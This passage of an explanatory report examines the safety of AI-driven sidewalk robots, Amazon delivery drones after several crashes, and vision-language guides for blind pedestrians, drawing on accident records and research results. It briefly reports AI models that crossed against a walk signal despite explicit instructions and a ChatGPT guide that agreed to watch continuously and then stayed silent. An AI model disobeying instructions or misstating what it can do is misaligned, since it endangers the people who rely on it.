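| Misread signal | Tallinn, 2026 | Separates the signal from the advertisement behind it | Gives a confident wrong answer, or a right one too late |
| Contact with a person | Arizona State, 2023; Arizona lawsuit (alleged) | Recognizes a person who has fallen | Delays a stop that needs only a depth sensor |
| Blocked path | Oregon State and UCLA, 2022; accessibility problems in a city pilot | Recognizes tracks, stairs and curb ramps as bad places to stop | Makes the robot hesitate, and so block the way, more often |
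| Fleet-wide fault | Chicago, 2026 | Lets a robot notice the crowd ahead and wait at its station | Gives every robot the same wrong idea at once |
| Conduct after a collision | Tallinn, 2026 (disputed) | Recognizes that an accident has happened | Lets the robot wrongly decide that it may leave |

The misread signal is the strongest case for using a VLM, which could use clues in the scene besides the lamp, such as people waiting at the curb or a bus that isn't slowing down. But current VLMs are not reliable at this. The agents in *RT-Safe* sometimes crossed without a walk signal despite explicit instructions. That simulator did not test the lighting at the Tallinn junction, so its results don't show whether a VLM would have done better there than Starship's software.

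A simpler precaution would be to treat a signal as red whenever the robot's confidence in its reading is low. But the robot may mistake one light for another with high confidence, and the precaution would then fail. Operators can avoid this problem by keeping robots away from a confusing junction, as Starship did after the collision, but they have to know in advance which junctions are confusing.

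Recognition matters less for avoiding contact with a person, because the robot should stop for anything its depth sensor detects in its path. If the Arizona State robot did move toward someone on the ground, the first things to check are whether its sensors covered the area close to its wheels and whether anything made it stop after the first impact.

In Chicago, each robot may have interpreted the sidewalk correctly and still followed a bad instruction. Limiting how many robots the dispatch system can send down one stretch of sidewalk would address that directly. A VLM on each robot might detect the crowding, but if all the robots took the same detour, they would crowd together somewhere else.

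After a collision, a fixed rule may also be safer than letting the robot decide what to do. An impact sensor could make the robot stop and call its operator, and the robot could stay nearby until a person released it. The robot would not have to work out who was at fault or whether anyone on a bus had fallen. The operator would need to answer quickly, though, since the robot might be standing in a traffic lane.

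## What happens when a delivery drone fails over a neighborhood?

A drone in trouble can hover, fly back, land somewhere else or fall. In November 2026, an 83-pound Amazon Prime Air drone hit a cable behind a house near Detroit and ended up on a garage roof, tangled in power lines. It injured nobody. Reports on this and earlier Prime Air accidents don't identify a VLM in the aircraft, so they are evidence about commercial drones, not VLMs.

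### Why a drone can't just stop

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises like a plane. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, the drone flies at about 67 miles per hour and delivers up to 7.5 miles from its launch point. At that speed, the flight home from the farthest customer takes almost seven minutes.

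A sidewalk robot uses little energy when it stops. A hovering drone has to hold up its whole weight with its propellers, which takes more power than cruising on wings. The time it can afford to wait is:

hover time = (*E* − *E*_home) / *P*

A drone can hover only until its battery has just enough energy left to fly home and land. If a drone has 1,000 watt-hours left, needs 700 to fly home and land, and uses 6,000 watts to hover, its spare 300 watt-hours let it wait for 300/6,000 of an hour, or three minutes. After that it can't get home and has to land wherever it can.

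The best response depends on the fault. A drone that has lost its data connection but flies normally can return. One with a broken propeller would cross miles of rooftops on the way back, so landing at once may be safer even if the nearest spot is poor. A drone that loses all thrust at 200 feet can do neither and falls to the ground in about 3.5 seconds.

Amazon calls its emergency procedure a "safe contingent landing". FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* describes it as a built-in feature that lands the drone immediately in unexpected situations. The drone therefore lands on whatever is below it, which could be a lawn, a swimming pool or a road.

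The MK30's design makes this harder. Its predecessor, the MK27, could land in a customer's yard and had enclosed propellers to protect people and pets. The MK30 has more exposed propellers and drops packages from about 13 feet up. That height keeps the propellers away from people during a normal delivery, but an emergency landing brings them down to where people are.

### What each layer of protection covers

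Drone designers can combine several protections, each of which covers only some failures:

| Protection | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Flight outside the permitted area | Obstacles inside the area |
| Spare propellers | Loss of one motor or propeller | A cable that holds the aircraft or damages several propellers |
| Several kinds of sensor | A false reading from one of them | A fault in the software that combines them |
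| Landing sites chosen in advance | A low battery or lost connection | A drone that can't reach the site, or a site that is no longer empty |
| Parachute | Loss of thrust high up | Loss of thrust near the ground |

Extra propellers help after a failure only if the remaining ones have power in reserve. When one of six propellers fails, the other five must each produce 20 percent more thrust (6/5 = 1.2). In a simple symmetrical layout, the controller may also have to shut down the opposite propeller to keep the aircraft level. The last four must then each produce 50 percent more thrust than before the failure (6/4 = 1.5). The MK30's wings and layout may change these figures.

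A parachute needs time to open, and a fall from the MK30's delivery height of 13 feet lasts about 0.9 seconds. A parachute is therefore more useful while the drone is cruising than when it is delivering to a customer's yard, where it is closest to people and cables.

### The accident in Huntington Woods

The fullest account of the accident comes from Gil (2026), in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*. On Friday, November 20, 2026, a couple in Huntington Woods, Michigan, were expecting a truck to bring their shampoo. Amazon instead notified them that a drone would arrive in seven minutes. The delivery then went as follows:

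1. The drone dropped the shampoo in the backyard.
2. As it climbed away, it hit a fiber-optic cable and lost a propeller.
3. It came down on a neighbor's garage and got tangled in power lines.
4. A Prime Air team arrived within 10 minutes, according to the garage's owner.
5. The team removed the drone at around 7:30 p.m. with help from the local utility, DTE Energy.

DTE briefly cut power to a nearby home for the removal, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026).

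The customer, Jim Brennan, watched it happen and said, "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire" (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). The drone had come down without hitting the cable, so it probably drifted sideways over the yard or took a different path up.

It is unclear whether the emergency procedure worked. Amazon told CNBC that the drone "landed on a resident's garage", according to an excerpt posted in *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes on House* (LampLighter, 2026). But Brennan said the drone "tried to go up" after losing the propeller. If so, it did not begin the immediate descent that a safe contingent landing requires.

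Accounts also differ on the order of events. According to the FAA's preliminary notice, the drone hit the cable and the garage before it got tangled in the power lines. According to DTE, as reported in CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* (2026), it got tangled in an electric line and then hit the roof. If the drone reached the roof first, it may still have had some control. The flight log should settle both questions.

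The FAA is investigating. On November 25, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told Gil that it was gathering information and had not decided whether to open its own investigation. Aviation Week describes both agencies as investigating, so the NTSB may have since opened a case, or the magazine may be referring to the information gathering. Neither agency is known to have published a cause.

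A similar accident happened almost exactly a year earlier, on November 18, 2025, when an MK30 in Waco, Texas, hit a thin overhead internet cable while climbing after a delivery. Amazon said the drone then made a safe contingent landing as designed. CNBC, as relayed by Air Freight News, described a video in which a utility line caught one of the six propellers, the motors shut down and the drone made a controlled descent. A drone that is barely moving forward has little control once all its motors stop, so the descent may have been less controlled than this description suggests.

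The NTSB classed the Waco accident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. That decision makes sense for one accident without injuries, but it means there is no NTSB report on how an MK30 behaves after hitting a cable, which would now be useful in Michigan. When another MK30 crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, FLYING questioned how well safe contingent landing works.

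### What investigators found at the test range

The NTSB has made findings on earlier accidents, including three crashes during testing in Oregon. On December 16, 2024, two MK30s flying in light rain cut power to all their propellers in midair. One fell from 217 feet, and four minutes later the other fell from 183 feet. According to the NTSB documents described by Claims Journal, false lidar readings had indicated that the drones were on the ground. A software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain.

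The older MK27 had two other landing sensors, metal prongs that the ground pushed in on contact. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. If each sensor gives a false landing signal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.001, this is about three in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single sensor. The variety of sensors matters as well as their number. Rain might confuse three lidar sensors at once, but it can't easily push in a metal prong.

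Three people familiar with the MK30 said the missing backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called that assumption irresponsible. It said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the drone now uses several inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident. Under the MK27's voting rule, as described, a lidar error alone would not have confirmed a landing, so the criticism seems fair for this failure.

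The third crash happened during a test of the emergency landing. On February 21, 2025, Amazon's staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 that was hovering there. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as intended, but hit the cart. After stopping on the ground, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

The NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. The drone descended to avoid a hazard above it, but descended into another hazard and then left the ground again when it should have stayed down. An emergency landing therefore needs its own obstacle check and a reliable way to keep the motors off afterward.

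### The crane in Tolleson

On October 1, 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's factual report, reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), gives the timing:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | The crane arrives at the site |
| 6:58 a.m. | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 a.m. | Workers raise the crane |
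| 9:49 a.m. | A drone hits the boom |
| About 9:58 a.m. | Another drone hits it |

A separate record in NTSB Reports (2025) gives the time of the later collision. Weather does not explain the collision, which happened in daylight with calm wind and ten miles of visibility.

Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane that goes up just after the morning scan can stand for about five hours before the next scan. More frequent scans would shorten this gap, but only an onboard sensor or a live report from the building site could close it.

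The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated the boom's height at 197 feet. The drone's data showed it flying at about 200 feet when recording stopped, 150 feet before the crane. The operator estimated that the drones hit the boom at 150 to 165 feet. If that estimate is right, the drones were well below their planned altitude, but the operator may have misjudged the height from the cab.

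The second collision looks easier to prevent. The first drone took less than two minutes to fly from the delivery center to the crane. If the second drone flew at a similar speed, it left about seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule that closes a route as soon as a drone on it stops sending data could have kept the second drone on the ground, even without software that recognizes cranes.

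The NTSB recorded no injuries, but one drone's battery caught fire, and police said one person was treated for smoke inhalation, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon resumed flights two days later. DroneDJ reports that the company told CNN its own review had found no problem with the drones or their technology, though it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The drones may well have worked as designed, but a design that lets two aircraft fly into a large crane in clear weather depends heavily on an accurate map.

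### Why cables and cranes are hard

Cranes are large but temporary, so a map that is correct at 7 a.m. can be wrong an hour later. Cables may stay up for years, but they are thin, so a survey may miss the line from a pole to a single house.

Cameras also have trouble with them. In an image that is *W* pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, an object of width *w* at distance *d* straight ahead covers about:

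pixels = (*W*/2) × (*w*/*d*)

A one-centimeter cable ten meters away covers a third of a pixel in an image 640 pixels wide. In an image 4,000 pixels wide, it covers two pixels, but a navigation model that shrinks its input would lose that detail. A camera that points down at the delivery spot also won't capture a cable overhead.

A drone leaving a yard has just flown down through clear air. If it could hold the same path in the wind as it climbed, it would avoid a fixed cable without having to detect it. This wouldn't help it avoid a crane on the way home.

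### What a vision-language model could add

VLMs could be most useful in choosing where to land. A depth sensor may register a covered swimming pool, an empty parking space and a patio all as flat, clear surfaces. A VLM might recognize that the pool cover won't hold an 83-pound drone and that a car may be about to use the parking space. It might also notice a child's toys on a lawn and judge the yard a bad choice even if no child is visible.

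A VLM could also infer a cable that is less than a pixel wide in the image, because two utility poles with a house between them suggest a line to the house. Researchers would need to test this on real yards, including many with poles but no cable in the way.

The safest time for such a check is before the flight. A model could examine recent images of each address and pass doubtful ones to a person while no drone is in the air. After the accident in Michigan, Brennan's home went on a no-drone list. A check before the shampoo order might have put the home on that list sooner, or moved the delivery spot to a clearer part of the yard.

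A drone's vision-language model could watch for cranes during flight and warn other drones. The warning could protect every later flight on the route, and would cause only a detour if it were false.

### What it would put at risk

The most obvious problem is how far a drone travels while a model decides what to do. At 67 miles per hour, it covers about 570 feet in the 5.8 seconds that Claude Fable 5.1 took per decision in *RT-Safe*. It covers more than 80 feet even in the 0.85 seconds that Cai and colleagues' drone model took per step. If a propeller breaks at the height of a cable, the drone may hit the ground before a slow model responds. Faster software therefore has to keep handling immediate reactions, such as stabilizing the aircraft and avoiding a nearby object.

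A remote model adds another weakness, since a drone may need an emergency landing precisely because it has lost its connection.

False alarms also matter more in the air than on a sidewalk, where an unnecessary stop is usually just a nuisance. An unnecessary emergency landing would bring a drone's exposed propellers down into a neighborhood. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. Suppose a real emergency occurs once in 100,000 flights, and a VLM wrongly orders a landing once in 10,000. The fleet would make about four unnecessary emergency landings a week and one necessary landing every two to three weeks.

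One way to limit the damage is to let the VLM reject a landing site but never approve one that the depth sensors have ruled out. This veto needs a time limit, because a drone that keeps rejecting imperfect sites will run out of battery and fall on whatever is below. The model should also be unable to stop the motors in flight. In the Oregon crashes, the drones' software wrongly registered that they had landed and shut off the motors in midair.

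Training could introduce further risks. Zhao and colleagues, whose WorldVLN system flies a small research drone, used this reward for each segment *j* of a flight:

reward = 0.9^(*j*−1) × (0.2 × trajectory + 0.7 × task + 0.1 × reference)

The trajectory term is higher when the drone's movements match an expert's. The task term is higher when the flight ends near the target, and the reference term keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. No separate term penalizes collisions or near misses, so a path that grazed a cable and ended at the target could still earn most of the reward. Chen and colleagues describe small collision penalties as typical in this field, but a small penalty may not be enough for a drone that flies over people.

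### The safeguards researchers recommend

Zhao and colleagues say their results are not evidence that WorldVLN is ready for unsupervised use in public. For deployment, they recommend human supervision, geofencing, limits on speed and altitude, an emergency stop, and checks on the drone's estimates of its position and motion.

These safeguards would have helped more in some of the Prime Air accidents than in others. Better altitude checks could have caught the false landing signals in Oregon, since a drone can't drop from 217 feet to the ground in an instant. A geofence would not have helped in Tolleson unless someone had added the crane to it. A person monitoring the yard in Huntington Woods might have helped, but only if they could see the cable in time to act.

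The emergency command for a delivery drone has to start a landing and keep the motors running until the drone is down, because cutting the power over a street would drop a heavy aircraft on whoever is below. Researchers can cut the power in a laboratory because a small drone there falls only a short distance. Zhao and colleagues, for example, flew a quadrotor that measured 25 centimeters between motors in an indoor arena three meters high.

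The outdoor flights took place in relatively enclosed areas and used a lidar sensor to estimate altitude. The researchers have not fully evaluated the system in bad weather, under strong changes in light, in crowded spaces or around moving obstacles, all of which a delivery drone can encounter in routine use.

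## Can a person safely follow directions from an AI guide?

A sighted person can usually follow an AI guide's directions safely, as long as they keep looking where they are going. For a blind or low-vision person, an AI guide can add useful information to what a cane or guide dog provides, but the tests so far do not support relying on it to avoid hazards or cross a street.

If smart glasses direct their wearer to a pharmacy on the left when the door is on the right, a sighted wearer looks up, finds the door and loses a few seconds. The main risk for sighted wearers is that the guide distracts them from the street. A blind wearer given the same wrong direction may walk into the wrong shop or off a curb, and discover the mistake only by touch or sound.

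Unlike the delivery fleets, some AI guides in public use are known to run on VLMs. One is ChatGPT's live video feature, which OpenAI has offered since December 2024.

### Six ways the advice can fail

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, asked GPT-4o for directions to the nearest empty seat in a photo. Its answer correctly used a table as a landmark, but also included a warning about a "wet floor sign" that wasn't there, even though the researchers had instructed it not to make things up.

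An AI guide can give a wrong direction or distance. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), a participant was pointing her phone forward when ChatGPT told her there was a staircase behind her, but there was no staircase there.

*Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (Valls, Tyrakowski and colleagues, 2026) found that the model Qwen-VL failed to report an obstacle in 47 percent of the street images that contained one.

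An AI guide's advice can arrive late. *OpenGlass* (Li and Yao, 2026) connected camera glasses to Gemini 2.5 Flash over the internet. The median wait between the end of a question and the first sound of the answer was 4.9 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers almost seven meters in that time.

**An overlay that hides something.** An arrow or label on see-through glasses covers part of the view. If it is *θ* degrees wide, it covers this width at distance *d*:

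width = 2 × *d* × tan(*θ*/2)

At a distance of 10 meters, a label 10 degrees wide covers 1.75 meters of the street, about the length of a bicycle.

An AI assistant can give confident advice from a poor image. A participant in *Sighted by Default* (2025) complained that an assistant used the internet to fill in what the camera hadn't captured clearly, and said "it doesn't even tell me it can't see clearly".

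The same failure can affect the two kinds of user quite differently:

| Failure | Sighted walker | Blind or low-vision walker |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | Looks, finds nothing and walks on | May step around nothing and into a real obstacle |
| Wrong direction or distance | Notices the mismatch | May walk away from the goal or toward traffic |
| Missed hazard | Usually notices it anyway | Depends on a cane, dog, hearing or remaining sight |
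| Late advice | Finds it annoying | May turn at the wrong place |
| Overlay hides something | May miss a cyclist or a step | Not a problem with speech, but may block some of a low-vision wearer's remaining sight |
| Confident advice from a poor image | Knows that the street is dark or the lens is covered | May not know that the image was poor |

### How well do models give walking directions?

In *Walk Well*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained WalkVLM, an early attempt at a VLM for this purpose, on 12,000 annotated videos of walks in Europe and Asia. To find out what a walker needs to be told, they blindfolded one person and had another give directions from behind. They then defined six kinds of reminder: obstacles, intersections, the width of the path, oncoming people and vehicles, drifting off course, and signs or landmarks. Of the 34 visually impaired people they surveyed, 88 percent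 approved of these categories. Some of the others worried that the model's prompts would be inaccurate.

Li, Zheng and colleagues tested that concern by asking models the same question about the same picture 100 times. They asked how many chairs there were, which was closer and whether any seat was free. In a separate test, five models gave directions to an empty seat in 13 indoor scenes. Each model produced 390 answers, and two graduate students judged whether each answer identified the right destination, gave a good route and warned correctly about obstacles.

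| Model | Destination correct | Route correct | Obstacles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 87% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 66% | 67% | 74% |
| LLaVA-Qwen | 40% | 38% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 13% | 64% |

A blind person needs all three to be right. GPT-4o got them wrong in 19, 8 and 16 percent of its answers, respectively, so between 57 and 81 percent of its answers were fully correct, depending on how often the errors fell in the same answer.

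The repeated questions showed that small changes to a scene could sharply lower a model's accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted three chairs correctly all 100 times in one arrangement and never in another. In 95 percent of attempts, GPT-4o recognized that a laptop and backpack meant a seat was taken, but it did so in only 7 percent when the objects were arranged differently. GPT-4V identified the closer of two chairs 97 percent of the time in one picture and 61 percent of the time in its mirror image.

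It is risky for a blind person to check an AI guide's answer by asking again. If the model gives the same wrong answer 100 times out of 100, its consistency makes the answer seem more reliable. Moving the camera before asking again may be a better check.

These were still pictures, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may well handle chairs better, but the UrbanGround results suggest that judging direction is still a weakness.

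*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) examined written advice for more varied scenes, using 1,152 photos of sidewalks and interiors paired with requests such as entering a particular shop. The researchers first asked a small panel of blind and low-vision people what makes a description useful. The panel preferred a brief overview followed by details, with clear directions and distances in meters or steps, and found generic warnings to watch out for cars less helpful.

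The researchers then had 25 sighted people score 2,112 responses, which three small open models had drafted and GPT-4o mini had revised. The scorers rated each response from 1 to 5 on direction, depth, safety, sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality, and marked whether it contained a hallucination. Two or three people scored each response.

The scorers judged most of the responses safe and actionable, but the models struggled to give the precise directions and distances that the blind panel had asked for. Safety meant pointing out physical hazards, so a response could be rated safe and still send someone the wrong way.

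Nearly 1,000 responses contained hallucinations, but the study's broad definition included repeated content and steps in the wrong order, so these responses did not necessarily invent an object. The overall rating correlated strongly with sufficiency (0.85) but much less with the hallucination mark (0.35). Part of that difference may come from marking hallucinations yes or no instead of on a five-point scale. Even so, a response that seemed complete could earn a good rating despite containing something false.

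### Missed hazards and false alarms

A guide that warns about everything never misses a hazard, but its user will soon stop listening. Valls and colleagues measured both kinds of error on more than 4,800 images from 89 cities, comparing the models' yes-or-no answers with those of human annotators:

| Hazard | Images with hazard | Missed by Qwen-VL | Missed by Gemma-4 | False alarms, Qwen-VL | False alarms, Gemma-4 |
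|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 2% | 8% | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Stairs | 4% | 10% | 26% | 4% | 4% |
| Street crossing | 13% | 14% | 46% | 17% | 3% |
| Bad surface | 13% | 50% | 37% | 6% | 16% |
| Vehicle nearby | 52% | 16% | 6% | 20% | 43% |
| Obstacle in the path | 81% | 47% | 22% | 30% | 54% |

(A false alarm rate is the share of images without the hazard in which the model reported one.)

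Rare hazards produce many false alarms even when a model is usually right. In 1,000 images with these rates, Qwen-VL would perform as follows on construction:

- 21 images show construction, and the model flags 19 of them.
- 979 images do not, and the model flags 61 of them.

Only 19 of the model's 80 warnings, or about one in four, would be correct. The model gives the right answer for 94 percent of the images, but someone who hears only the warnings would find it wrong most of the time.

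Valls and colleagues also combined the answers into a risk score for each image. Qwen-VL rated 29 percent of the moderate- and high-risk images as safe or low risk, and Gemma-4 did the same for 31 percent. Qwen-VL was no better than chance at judging whether a vehicle at a crossing was moving, since a single image contains little information about motion. The researchers designed the system to map risky streets before a trip, so Qwen-VL's processing time of 24 seconds per image is acceptable.

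*ForeSightGuide* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce unnecessary warnings by predicting where moving obstacles will go and ignoring those that pose no threat. In tests on real traffic scenes, it missed 11.2 percent of hazards and gave about three redundant alerts per ten outputs. If the misses were independent, it would have about a 30 percent chance (0.888¹⁰) of warning about every hazard on a walk with ten hazards.

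### Is there time to react?

OpenGlass avoids most of the internet delay by running its model on a laptop near the wearer. The median time to the first sound is 0.99 seconds, and 97.5 percent of answers start within two seconds. Its instructions ask the model to warn about hazards within three meters. The time left to react is:

time left = *d*/*v* − *t*

Here *d* is the distance to the hazard, *v* is walking speed and *t* is the latency. With *d* = 3 meters, *v* = 1.4 meters per second and *t* = 0.99 seconds, the wearer has about 1.15 seconds to hear the warning, understand it and stop. One of the system's answers recommends going around a trash can to the right, and just saying that could take longer than 1.15 seconds. The latency also excludes the time the wearer takes to ask a question. The system therefore suits someone who stops to ask better than someone who wants warnings while walking.

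Li and Yao tested the system on 120 images from its own camera, and the results show why "success" needs a careful definition here too:

| Task | Images | Declined to answer | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a hazard | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Find an object | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Read a sign | 24 | 0 | 9 |
| Read a QR code | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Judge image quality | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The model had a 100 percent success rate at object finding because the researchers counted a safe refusal as a success, and it refused every time. Refusing is safer than inventing a location, but it doesn't help the user find the object.

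The sign-reading errors are more worrying. The model judged image quality well when asked to, yet it never declined to read a sign. Letting a closely related model reason before answering lowered its average quality score for sign reading from 1.08 to 0.33 out of 2. A separate image check before each answer might catch some of these errors.

Li and Yao call the system a research prototype, not a certified navigation aid. They say it cannot safely handle street crossings, dense crowds, moving vehicles or rapidly changing obstacles, and they warn against using it in place of a cane, guide dog or mobility training. They have not yet tested it with blind users.

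### When people trust a guide too much

A blind person often can't tell whether an AI guide's description is correct or merely plausible. *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) presents an AI agent that describes street-view images to blind people before a trip. The study found 72 percent of its descriptions accurate. Many of the errors were plausible additions, misread text or misplaced objects, which are hard to detect without seeing the image. A user at home has time to check a description, but a user on the street may already be acting on it.

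*I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), which presents a touch-and-sound map for blind readers, summarizes earlier evidence on overreliance on AI. In one study, when blind and low-vision participants believed a recognition tool's output, they were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. Another study found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance, though its participants were crowdworkers doing a visual task.

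Experience does not necessarily correct misplaced trust. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed the model's minor errors on their own camera aim or the lighting. Someone who thinks they took a bad photo has no reason to trust the model less next time.

Blind users also appear to trust AI less when the stakes are higher. The same participants wanted to double-check information about medicine. In *Say It My Way* (2026), participants trusted an AI system less for navigation and judging distance than for other tasks. *NaviNote* (2026), which studied a system of spoken notes attached to places, found only one case in 605 in which a participant accepted an invented answer. That answer was about who a statue depicted, so this result is weak evidence of how people would respond if told wrongly that a path was clear.

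A guide can also mislead people about what it can do. All eight participants in the ChatGPT study tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the label on a bottle he was turning. It agreed, then stayed silent as he turned the bottle all the way around. Another asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before finding it.

On a sidewalk, a promise like that is dangerous because the user may take silence to mean the path is clear. The app showed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the text disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it.

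A simple calculation shows how trust can cancel the benefit of a second aid. Suppose a cane finds 95 percent of ground-level hazards, the guide finds 88.8 percent, as ForeSightGuide did in its tests, and their misses are independent:

- The cane alone misses 5 percent.
- The cane and guide together miss 0.05 × 0.112 ≈ 0.6 percent.
- If the user relaxes and the cane finds only half the hazards, together they miss 0.5 × 0.112 = 5.6 percent.

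The figures for the cane are invented, but they show that a fairly good guide can leave someone slightly worse off if it makes them careless with the cane.

### Distraction

Sighted people can check advice only if they are looking at the street. While a walker spends two seconds reading a label on their glasses, a cyclist at 20 kilometers per hour covers 11 meters. Glasses may still be better than a phone, which draws the eyes downward and occupies a hand, but even with the street in view, the wearer may not notice what is happening there.

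*From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026), a survey of smart glasses, asks researchers to measure whether feedback from the glasses changes wearers' awareness of hazards. The studies of walking advice described above tested the accuracy or usefulness of the advice and do not show how much a display distracts a sighted pedestrian.

For blind people, the distraction comes mainly through sound. They use traffic noise to judge the direction of a street and echoes to detect walls and openings. Even a correct warning can do harm if it covers the sound of an approaching car. In *Sighted by Default*, 14 of 15 participants wanted audio that left their ears free to hear their surroundings. One participant in *Say It My Way* worried that using the AI system "would take away from my awareness of my surrounding".

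### Testing with the right people

Much of the research uses sighted people as stand-ins for blind users. Yuan and colleagues used blindfolded volunteers, and sighted people did most of the scoring in the study by Kim and colleagues. The smart-glasses survey by Gao and colleagues describes one pair of navigation glasses tested on sighted people, some of them blindfolded, and another whose studies covered individual components instead of navigation by blind users.

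Testing with blindfolded sighted people avoids putting blind people at risk from an unproven system, but someone who has just put on a blindfold lacks the skills of an experienced cane user and may be more frightened by an error or more dependent on the guide.

The type of user also affects how well a model performs. *VLAN* (2026) tested route guidance for three types of user. One model, Llama 3.2, had a success rate of 55.8 percent for a humanoid, 18.3 percent for a blind or visually impaired person and 7.5 percent for a wheelchair user. A single average for all "pedestrians" would hide most of that difference.

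*InSight* (2026) has a more realistic design. It compared Apple Maps with two versions of an AI assistant, in a study of 21 visually impaired people who all used a white cane. Each participant walked in unfamiliar areas, on routes about 300 meters long with five turns and two signalized intersections. Matching the routes makes the comparison fairer. However, only three participants were blind, so the study would reveal less about people with no usable sight.

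Zhang and colleagues want evidence from whole routes that includes how users respond and how often they have near misses. Together with the failures above, this suggests that a trial should record at least:

- **Warning delay:** the time from when a hazard comes into view to when the person has heard the warning.
- **Missed hazards:** hazards the guide did not report, including any that the cane found first.
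- **False alarms:** warnings with no hazard, counted per kilometer or per hour of walking.
- **Near misses:** sudden stops, steps into danger and moments when a companion had to intervene.

Near misses matter because safety precautions can keep a system's failures from causing injuries. In the ChatGPT study, two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when necessary, so an injury count would make the system look safer than it would be for someone walking alone.

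### Why blind people want these tools anyway

In *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a review of 108 studies of navigation technology, Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) found that the white cane and guide dog remain the most trusted aids. But a cane can't detect a low sign at head height, and neither a cane nor a dog can read a shop's name or work out a new route around construction.

Blind people describe the same gaps. A navigation app can announce that the user has arrived, but as a participant in *Sighted by Default* pointed out, "there are 20 shops here—which one do I want?" A ChatGPT user similarly complained that GPS apps give directions but don't describe what is along the way.

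Even imperfect descriptions can fill part of that gap. When one low-vision participant couldn't make out a building's glass doors, ChatGPT directed her toward a bright area next to them. She followed the light, listened for people coming in and found the entrance. She could check the advice with her remaining sight and her hearing, which made it much safer to follow.

| Aid | What it does well | Main limits | Cost and availability |
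|---|---|---|---|
| White cane | Detects ground-level obstacles, drops and changes in texture instantly by touch | Misses hazards at head height, and is awkward in crowds | Cheap, with no battery or connection |
| Guide dog | Leads around obstacles and stops at crossings | Can't read signs or plan a new route | About $60,000 to breed, raise and train at one major school, which bears the cost |
| Remote human helper | Describes a live scene and answers questions | Can struggle to describe a busy scene fast enough, and sees private surroundings | Volunteers may not be available, and a professional service can cost $65 a month |
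| AI guide | Reads text, describes scenes and answers repeated questions | Invents details, gives poor directions and may answer late | Available at any hour, though it may need a subscription and a connection |

The cane's great advantage is that its feedback comes from the obstacle itself, so although it can miss an obstacle, it can't indicate one that isn't there. Like a guide dog, it also leaves the user's hearing free.

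Participants in the ChatGPT study used the tools in line with these strengths. In hallways, people with canes seldom asked about obstacles the cane would find and instead asked about elevators and signs. One of them said that such tools are "never going to replace good old-fashioned human mobility skills".

Human helpers are the closest alternative to an AI guide because they can also read signs and describe a scene. One participant preferred ChatGPT's quick responses to the delays and glitches of remote human assistance. But a person watching the video can warn of an approaching car without being asked, which the ChatGPT system those participants used could not do.

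## When should an agent stop or ask for help, and who answers?

A navigation agent should ask for help before it enters a place where it can't safely wait, such as a crosswalk or a railroad crossing. If it stops after entering, the danger grows until a person answers, and how long that takes depends on how many other machines need help at the same time.

### When stopping is unsafe

Sidewalk robots, unlike drones, can use standing still as their safe state. How safe it is depends on where the robot stands and for how long. In a traffic lane:

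vehicles that reach the robot = vehicles per minute × minutes stopped

If three vehicles pass each minute, a robot that waits in the road for an answer will encounter an average of 0.5 vehicles in 10 seconds and nine in three minutes. Waiting three minutes beside a wall on a wide sidewalk would hardly matter.

Suppose a truck blocks a robot's view of the signal when the robot is halfway across a seven-meter road. At 1.4 meters per second, either curb is 2.5 seconds away, so the robot could be off the road before a remote supervisor understands its video. It should brake if something is directly in its way. Otherwise it should leave the road, usually by finishing the crossing, because drivers will expect it to.

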